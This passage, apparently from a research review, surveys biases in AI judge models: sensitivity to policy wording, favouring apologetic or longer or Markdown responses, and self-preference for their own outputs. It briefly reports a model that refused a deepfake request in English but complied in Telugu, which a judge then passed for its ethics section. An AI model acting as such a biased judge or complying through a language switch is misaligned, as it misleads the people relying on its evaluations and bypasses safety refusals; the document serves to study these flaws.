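A judge that reads its policy can still react to text that contains no rules. Weng and colleagues added irrelevant metadata to the policy, such as a version number and an audit timestamp. Across the four small judges, 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and only 8 from unsafe to safe. Some of these changes are noise, which the test doesn't subtract, but noise alone would be unlikely to favor one direction so strongly. The judges may treat an official-looking policy as stricter than a plain one.

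On one record, a small rewording of the policy changed both the judge's verdict and its reasoning. An agent had republished copyrighted public-health material on a blog, and people had labeled the record safe under both readings. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it safe in all three runs with the base policy. When "is prohibited from" replaced "must not", it judged the record unsafe, saying the agent lacked authorization to use copyrighted text. With the policy in the passive voice, it described the same action as harmless paraphrasing for educational purposes.

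The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on this test. Rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning caused no more changes in its judgments than rerunning the identical prompt. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips were on clear records under such rewrites. That share is hard to interpret because it includes the judge's ordinary noise. Three of the five rewrites preserved the meaning, and about two thirds of the labeled records were clear in the smaller samples that most of the judges saw. If the flips were random, about 40% would fall in this group, so 31% isn't evidence of a special weakness.

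The judge that looks most reliable also changes with the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges to rewording under the first base policy (1.1% above noise) and the most sensitive under the second (6.1%).

### Responses that only sound safe

By default, a judge may also base its safety judgments on features of the response that have little to do with safety. Refusals often begin with an apology, so a model could learn to treat an apology as a sign of a safe response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm.

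In their first test, the judge compared a response with the same response with an apology added at the start. For example, one prompt asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Both versions gave the same tweets, but one began with a sentence apologizing that a chatbot could not respond to this. The judge chose the safer response or declared a tie, and the correct answer was always a tie. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and reported the apologetic version's net win rate, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses.

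In the second test, which was closer to ordinary use, the judge compared responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

| Judge | Net win rate of the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
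| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the eleven judges clearly favored the apology in the first test. The effect was much smaller in the second, presumably because the two responses differed in ways that mattered more. But a change of 10 to 15 points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

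Command R instead penalized the apology. It penalized an invented citation almost as heavily (−48). Both changes put an unusual sentence at the start of the response, so Command R may have been reacting to that rather than to the apology itself. Most of the other judges also marked the invented citation down, by up to 19 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had expected judges to treat the citation as a sign of safety, because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. A closing offer of further help, which is also common in polite refusals, had no consistent effect, so the apology was the only cue that most judges favored.

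These are mostly 2024 models, and newer judges may be less susceptible. The bias also appeared in judges that would pass an ordinary check of agreement with human annotators. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not necessarily more robust.

The instructions stayed the same and only the responses changed, so the results show what the judges associate with "safer" by default. They don't show whether a judge would still favor the apology under a policy that excluded it. To test that, a researcher could add a rule that only the content after any apology counts, and see whether the net win rate falls to zero. If it did, the bias would be much less worrying, because a developer could remove it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

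A similar mistake occurred in an actual evaluation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a prompt asking how to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission. Two models refused in English. Both answered when the prompt was in Telugu, and one listed the steps and ended with a short section on ethical considerations. The AI judge found that response acceptable, citing the ethics discussion. Here the model under evaluation wrote the safe-sounding passage, rather than a researcher, but a single case can't show how common the mistake is.

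None of this shows that judges overrate genuine refusals, because the added apology didn't change whether a response complied. Whether a refusal is the better response also depends on what the judge has to assess. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers chose evasive replies when their only instruction was to pick the more harmless one. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbot guardrails, participants reported their own reactions rather than applying a policy. They reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The chatbot's response explained about 22% of the variation in their views of what was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

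A judge that stands in for users should mark a blunt refusal down, while a judge that applies a strict safety policy may have to mark the same refusal up. Favoring refusals under both instructions is evidence that a judge's default is overriding its instructions, but a judge that favors them only when the prompt asks which response is safer may just be answering the question.

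## Longer and more polished responses

AI judges have a reputation for favoring long responses, but this can mean three different things. A judge may choose longer responses because they are often better, choose them even when the extra words add nothing, or choose them despite instructions to ignore length or prefer the shorter response. Only the third is, strictly speaking, evidence that judges follow their own defaults instead of the principles they are given.

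Suppose a user asks how long to soft-boil an egg. One response is "Six minutes, then cold water." Another gives the same answer and adds that an egg straight from the fridge needs longer. A third repeats the six-minute time in four phrasings. A judge that prefers the second response to the first is probably right, while one that prefers the third to the first overrates length. If the rubric also includes a rule to prefer the shorter of two responses with the same content, a judge that still picks the third over the first is ignoring its instructions.

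### Judges that choose the longer response

The simplest evidence of length bias is a correlation between response length and verdicts on ordinary pairs. Norman and colleagues found almost no such correlation on MT-Bench, so they conclude that people who validate judges no longer need to give length bias much attention, at least under standard pairwise rubrics.

Their figures look too small to support much of a conclusion. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length completely would still typically show a chance correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, but for most of the 21 judges the correlation was below 0.005. One possible cause, though only a guess, is that the researchers showed each pair in both orders. If the length gap changes sign when the responses swap places, but the recorded verdict still refers to the same response, the two halves cancel and the correlation is near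 zero whatever the judge prefers. A correlation near zero would also be a strange result for a good judge if longer responses on MT-Bench are better on average.

Longer and more polished responses are often better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that splits a response's win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the response contains. According to that analysis, longer responses win more often mainly because they contain more information.

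In 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction for leaderboards in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The correction uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdict partly from length. Without a further term for the prompt, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a + bL,$$

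where $a$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $L$ is the length gap on a scale that limits the influence of extreme gaps, and $b$ is how strongly the verdicts lean toward length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.8$ and the model's responses are usually longer, with $L = 0.5$. The log-odds are then 0.6, which is a win rate of about 65%. Setting $L$ to zero leaves 0.2, or about 55%. The length-controlled win rate is 55%, and the other ten points came with the extra length.

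The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so the judge had probably favored longer responses more than people do. But the regression can't distinguish padding from information. If longer responses are usually more complete, $b$ is positive even for a perfect judge, and the correction lowers scores that were deserved. The correction is sensible for a leaderboard where models can score higher by writing more, but it is weak evidence that a judge overrates length.

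### Extra words that add nothing

To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to compare responses of equal quality. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken responses, used pairs that people had rated as ties and in which one transcript was at least five tokens (word pieces) longer. Every judge leaned toward the longer response. Tied responses may still differ in quality, but using ties removes most of the obvious differences.

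The bias had little effect on the final ranking. GPT-4o-Audio still reached a correlation above 0.9, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the longer responses didn't come from any particular model. If one model family wrote longer responses than the others, the bias would change the ranking and could look like self-preference.

A more direct method is to lengthen answers deliberately. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write a fairly good answer and a weaker one to each of 500 mathematics and science questions. They then had a language model lengthen one of the answers, telling it not to go beyond what the original covered. The judge compared the two answers before and after the change, and a rerun without any change showed how often its choice varied anyway. In a separate test on the same questions, the researchers rewrote answers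 in an emotional tone.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on a rerun | After padding | After an emotional rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.3% | 30.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| GLM-4 | 3.0% | 11.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.6% | 11.6% | 34.9% |

Padding changed more verdicts than noise did for every judge, but rarely more than one in ten. The figures count changes in either direction, and Ye and colleagues report that some judges turned against very long answers while others came to favor them. In their example, the padded answer is also chattier, with phrases like "ya know", so a judge might have reacted to the tone rather than the length.

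*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests whether a judge can tell useful length from filler. The first set has 50 pairs with the same content, in which a model had tried to expand one response from an average of 64 words to 178. A judge should call these ties. The second set has 25 pairs in which a program cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version is better. A judge biased toward length will favor the longer response in both sets, not just the second. The prompt requested a verdict with reasons but included no criteria, so the test measures the judges' defaults.

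The table below compares his results with Norman and colleagues' correlations for the same judges. The preference for the longer response is the share of pairs where the longer response won minus the share where the shorter one won.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict, ordinary pairs | Preference for the longer response, same content | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
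| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro have clear length preferences that did not show up in the correlation on ordinary pairs. With 50 pairs, the standard error of each preference can be as high as 0.14, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may be neutral. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik counted whichever response was longer, which in those pairs was the original, with no added filler.

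The objection about quality is harder to sustain when the padded answer is wrong. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* padded wrong answers from RewardBench, a set of pairs with one better and one worse response, and used Qwen 3 4B as the judge. The judge's consistency, meaning how often its verdict stayed the same after the padding, averaged 73.9%. This was lower than for any other change in the study, including swapped positions and invented popularity claims. Consistency rose to 83.5% when the judge reasoned before answering.

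Reasoning didn't help in the same way when neither response was wrong. On Soumik's pairs, prompting for step-by-step analysis shifted GPT-4o's preference for the longer response from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. Reasoning probably helps a judge resist padding when there is an error to find, but otherwise it may help the judge find arguments for the fuller answer.

Judge models also differed widely on the verbosity items in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025). GPT-4o was right on 71.6%, GPT-4o-mini on 52.8% and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22.6%. If the items were two-way choices, Claude 3.5 Haiku did far worse than chance, which suggests a systematic preference for the wrong answer. All three reached 88% to 91% when a second model checked their reasoning for signs of bias, so they could apparently recognize the better answer.

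*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that reward models can also prefer shorter responses. The researchers rewrote solutions to school math problems to be at least two or three times longer without changing the final answer, then tested five reward models. The correct solution was the concise one in one condition and the verbose one in the other. A model that ignores length would be equally accurate in both.

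| Reward model | Accuracy when the concise solution is correct | Accuracy when the verbose solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Of the five reward models, only DeBERTa favored longer responses, while the other four favored shorter ones. The results for the three Skywork models are consistent with the earlier finding that a Skywork judge lacked the usual length bias. Reward models don't read a rubric, so these results are about what models can learn from preference labels. They are still a reason not to assume that a judge favors longer responses by default.

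### Markdown, tone and citations

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content once as plain prose and once in Markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw all 50 pairs in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the strongest preferences for Markdown but did not prefer longer responses, so a developer can't infer one preference from the other.

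Formatting can make a response easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik and a volunteer therefore chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Four of the five judges picked Markdown in 73% to 97% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 53%. Comparing the judges with human readers is the right kind of control, but two annotators are too few to establish what readers prefer, particularly when one of them designed the study.

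The preference for Markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred Markdown every time on mathematics questions, where a numbered derivation may help. On creative writing, the preference was +0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). The overall preference for Markdown is therefore probably only partly justified.

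Tone also affects judges' verdicts. In Ye and colleagues' table above, emotional rewrites changed 20% to 35% of verdicts on the same questions where padding changed 2% to 12%. Judges became less accurate when the better answer had the emotional wording and more accurate when the weaker one had it, so on the whole they preferred a neutral tone. Most people would probably also prefer a neutral answer to a mathematics question, but a rubric about correctness requires the judge to choose the better answer even if its tone is odd.

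Ye and colleagues also added fake citations to answers in 150 pairs from preference datasets. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts, compared with 9% when it judged the unchanged pairs again. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15%, compared with 14%. Some of the judges' written explanations gave the citation as a reason for preferring the answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that most of their judges penalized an invented citation, but those judges were asked which response was safer. Judges may see a citation as a sign of care when choosing the better answer, but as an irrelevant insertion when choosing the safer one.

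### When the prompt says that length does not count

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, contains the best-known test with an instruction about length. The researchers took 23 responses that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Their standard prompt told the judge not to let length influence its evaluation.

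GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded response in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in 2 of 23 (8.7%). In GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, a default seems to have overridden an explicit instruction. GPT-4 may have obeyed the instruction, or it may have rejected the padded lists anyway. We can't tell which, because there was no condition in which the prompt didn't mention length.

The later padding tests also show that judges differ a lot, but they don't fill this gap, because Soumik's basic prompt didn't mention length and Ye and colleagues kept the judge's instructions fixed.

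*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) audits Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' responses to 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. The paper's judge prompt addresses length and style in more than one sentence. Its rubric covers correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rubric includes a note that short answers typically score higher on conciseness, and its style criterion discourages unnecessary or long lists. The prompt also includes the instruction "do not favor longer responses, or responses stylistically similar to your output".

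The judge compares the two responses on each criterion, considers how much weight each criterion deserves for the task, and gives an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Feuer and colleagues tested how well the overall verdict follows from the judge's own scores. If $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$ are the scores for comparison $i$ and $o_i$ is the overall verdict, they fitted

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

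and a second version with squares and products of the scores. The share of the variation in verdicts that the better version can't predict is the unexplained share. The table also gives how often the researchers' program failed to find a score in the judge's output, in which case it recorded "no preference".

| Judge | Unexplained share | Scores not found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
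| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

The missing scores must account for some of DeepSeek-R1-32B's result, since a row of ties filled in for missing scores predicts nothing. They can't explain QwQ-32B's result, because few of its scores were missing and more than half of the variation still remained unexplained.

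The unexplained share can also be high for a judge that follows the rubric perfectly, because the rubric requires different weights for different tasks. Suppose correctness and style vary independently, and a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half. Every verdict follows from the judge's scores, but the best single set of weights treats the two criteria equally and explains only 50% of the variation in verdicts.

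This defense works only if the criteria are fairly independent, but most pairs of criteria in the audit had rank correlations above 0.93. If the correlation between correctness and style is $\rho$, the unexplained share in the example falls to $(1-\rho)/2$, which is 3.5% at $\rho = 0.93$. If individual judgments were that strongly correlated, changing weights would explain almost none of the results in the table.

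The high correlations between criteria are also a problem. Completeness and conciseness should often favor different responses, because extra material helps with one and hurts with the other. If a judge's scores on the two rise and fall together, it is probably recording one general impression on all five criteria. The conciseness criterion is meant to protect short responses, but it can't if a judge that likes a long response also scores it as concise.

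Some of the researchers had reached a related conclusion in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), where Feuer, Dickerson and others reported that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that judges' preferences didn't track results on tests of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The audit's result is narrower. It shows that many verdicts depend on something other than the judge's stated scores, but not that this factor is length. Adding the length gap to the regression as a sixth predictor would have been a simple way to check.

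### What a strict test would need

Few studies give a judge a rubric that rewards brevity or plain text and then count how often the judge follows it. None of those above does, so they can't show how often current judges follow their own defaults on length or formatting instead. The test with padded lists comes closest, but it used only 23 items and judges from 2023.

Soumik's pairs would be a good starting point, with a rubric that favors the shorter response when two give the same information. Llama 3.3 70B's preference of +0.44 means it chose the longer response on 44% to 72% of the pairs, depending on how many ties it declared. On those pairs, the rubric would conflict with the judge's default. Running the same pairs with a rule that length must not count would distinguish judges that can ignore length from those that can reward brevity.

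The same approach works for formatting, and the rubric can be realistic. A company that sends its answers as text messages has good reason to prefer plain prose, because Markdown symbols would appear as stray asterisks. With a formatting preference of +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Pro's default would conflict with that rubric on 76% to 88% of the pairs.

The test should keep the truncated answers. In those pairs the shorter response leaves out information, so the brevity rule doesn't apply and the longer one should still win. A judge that also switched to the shorter response there would be choosing by length, and its high score on the padded pairs would wrongly suggest that it understood the rule.

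## Responses written by the judge itself

A judge with a preference for long or heavily formatted responses will favor any model that writes that way, which may include itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own responses more than their quality justifies. Family preference is the same tendency toward responses from related models, such as a smaller model from the same company. Either can distort a benchmark that also evaluates the judge or a related model.

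Counting how often a judge picks its own responses can't measure self-preference, because those responses may be better. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and picked its own 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models picked Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen underrated them. Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time, so a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that Qwen slightly favored itself.

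### Using human scores as the reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people to measure quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 responses on six criteria, including helpfulness, conciseness and logical correctness. Three trained annotators scored every response with the same rubric, and their average became the reference score. The researchers then fitted a regression that, slightly simplified, has the form

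$$\text{judge's score} = c_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_j \cdot \text{family} + \text{error}.$$

Here $S$ is the reference score, $c_j$ reflects how lenient judge $j$ is, $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and $\gamma_j$ is its self-preference. "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "family" does the same for responses by related models. In the researchers' illustration, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25. If people give two responses a score of 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one by another model and 0.65 to its own.

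GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B clearly disfavored its own responses, mostly because it gave them low scores for faithfulness to the source text. The Claude and GPT judges also favored responses from related models, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The researchers checked whether length explained these results by adding a term for each response's length relative to the others for the same prompt. The judges gave longer responses higher scores, but the link almost vanished once the regression included the human scores, and the self-preference estimates barely changed. This check can't detect a preference for longer responses that judges and people share.

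The estimated self-preference was small, around 0.02 on a scale whose maximum is 1, with average scores mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so self-preference could decide which of them ranks higher.

Effects this small could also come from noise in the human scores, which makes the fitted $\beta_j$ too low. Suppose a judge's responses really are 0.10 better than the others and the true $\beta_j$ is 0.8, so the judge fairly scores them 0.08 higher. If noise halves the fitted $\beta_j$ to 0.4, the regression explains only 0.04 of that, and the other 0.04 looks like self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect human ratings can inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with average scores from AI judges outside the tested families, so noise is less likely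 to explain the whole effect.

### Judges that can't tell which response is better

Chen and colleagues measured self-preference on open-ended tasks by asking judges which of two responses was more helpful or more truthful. They took the win rate a judge gave its own responses and subtracted the win rate a panel gave them. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. The gap was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and 2.1 points for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased.

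However, a very small judge may be guessing. A judge that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives it 8%, the gap is 42 points even though the judge has no preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on the responses that Chen and colleagues had published. They took the pairs in which the judge's own response was worse and measured how likely the judge was to pick it anyway. Then they replaced it with another model's response that had also lost to the same opposing response, and measured again. If the judge was more likely to pick its own response, the difference is a better estimate of self-preference.

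| Judge | Probability of picking its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge picked the worse response about half the time, whether or not it had written that response. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favored their own responses, so self-preference grew with size on this measure.

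Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way and found that the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. After the correction, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The correction may still leave some quality differences, because it matches responses only on whether they lost. If Qwen2.5-32B loses narrowly where a weaker model loses badly, it would have a good reason to judge its own losing response more favorably.

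### Self-preference under pass-or-fail criteria

Unlike a question about helpfulness, a rule such as "no commas" leaves no room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether explicit criteria remove self-preference. Twelve models wrote responses and then judged all of them, usually one criterion at a time. The models were three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models, three sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B (an open model from OpenAI), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

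The study used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as the rule about commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. For these, 5,685 unit tests served as criteria, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for medical conversations. No program can check those, so the reference was the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family.

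The researchers took the criteria that a response really failed and counted how often the judge marked them as passed. If $O(J,G)$ is this false-pass rate for judge $J$ on responses by model $G$, the self-preference ratio is

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over models outside the judge's family}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38.0%) as passed. Its average false-pass rate for models outside its family was 1.88%, so its ratio is about 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures, but it wrongly passed 22.3% of other models' failures, so its ratio is only 1.71.

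| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
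| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

The median ratio is 1.07 on IFEval, 1.44 on LiveCodeBench and 1.02 on HealthBench, so the typical judge favors itself only a little, except on code. Only two judges had ratios clearly above 1 on IFEval. But the ratio can't show much bias in a judge that misses nearly every failure. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models' failures, so its ratio could not exceed 1.04.

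GPT-5's ratio of 20 comes from few programs. LiveCodeBench has about 32 tests per problem here, so 337 failed tests are equivalent to about ten completely wrong programs. If GPT-5 wrongly judges one of its programs correct, it will probably mark most of that program's tests as passed. The researchers calculated the confidence interval (16.6 to 24.6) by resampling individual verdicts rather than whole programs, so it is probably too narrow.

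A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, the researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on those of one other model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio fell to 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Mistakes that are harder to spot therefore seem to explain a large part of the ratio, but not all of it.

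On HealthBench, the researchers calculated how much each judge shifted the final scores after correcting for its general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 too many, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 too many. Five of the twelve judges gave themselves too few. These figures depend on the panel being right, and its members agreed only moderately with doctors. The panel also included a model from every judge's family, which can hide self-preference. When the researchers left the judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

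On IFEval, judges favored their own responses much more when they compared two responses than when they checked responses against criteria, even though the pairwise prompt included the same criteria. The researchers ran this test only on the open models. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking the whole list at once.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three effort levels, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. A ratio can rise even when a judge makes fewer mistakes about its own responses. For example, if its false-pass rate fell from 36% to 16% on its own responses and from 36% to 10% on the others, the ratio would rise from 1.0 to 1.6. On open-ended tasks,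 Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with an ordinary one built on the same pretrained model. The gap was 2.6 points for the ordinary model, and 4.8 and 0.6 points for the reasoning models.

### Length, familiar text and recognition

Pombal, Rei and Martins then looked for properties of a response that could explain the effect. The ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own responses to 5.32 for the longest on LiveCodeBench, and from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench. It had no clear trend on IFEval. The researchers suggest that longer responses are harder to check, which would mean that the judge's own leanings matter most when it can't easily verify the answer.

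Another possible cause is that a judge favors familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity like its own, whoever wrote it. If so, its own responses should do no better than other equally familiar ones. Among the quarter of responses that each judge found most familiar, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, but it was 0.94 on IFEval. This test is weak because the judge's own responses may still be the most familiar ones within that quarter. Very few of its own responses were in the other three quarters, so the ratios there are unreliable.

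The researchers also asked nine judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own responses that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). These results fit the idea that judges favor text they recognize as their own, but they could also arise if judges are more likely to claim responses they think are good.

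Changing the wording reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and checked that the content stayed roughly the same. In the attractive style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The gap may have fallen partly because the rewritten responses are more alike.

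*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes a much smaller change, replacing two words with synonyms. When the judge's own answer was the worse one, this raised accuracy from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small-24B and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2. It also made the judges worse at recognizing their own text. Both judges still chose the wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The questions tested reading comprehension, so a judge that had misread the passage would probably prefer its own wrong answer regardless of the wording.

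### Telling the judge who wrote the response

If authorship matters by itself, a label naming the author should change the verdict even when the response stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which the judge couldn't recognize its own writing style, because the models wrote no prose. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, so only the choices differed. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

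The same ten models then scored every selection on originality, coherence and two other criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7 with the lowest and highest scores defined. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's selections high scores. After the researchers controlled for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Judges with opposite leanings can still average out to near zero, though, and the effect varied a lot between judges when the analysis included all ten.

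In the labeled test, each judge scored selections described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The label changed scores by 0.43 points, while the true author changed them by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The table compares each judge's labeled scores with its scores for the same selections without a label.

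| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
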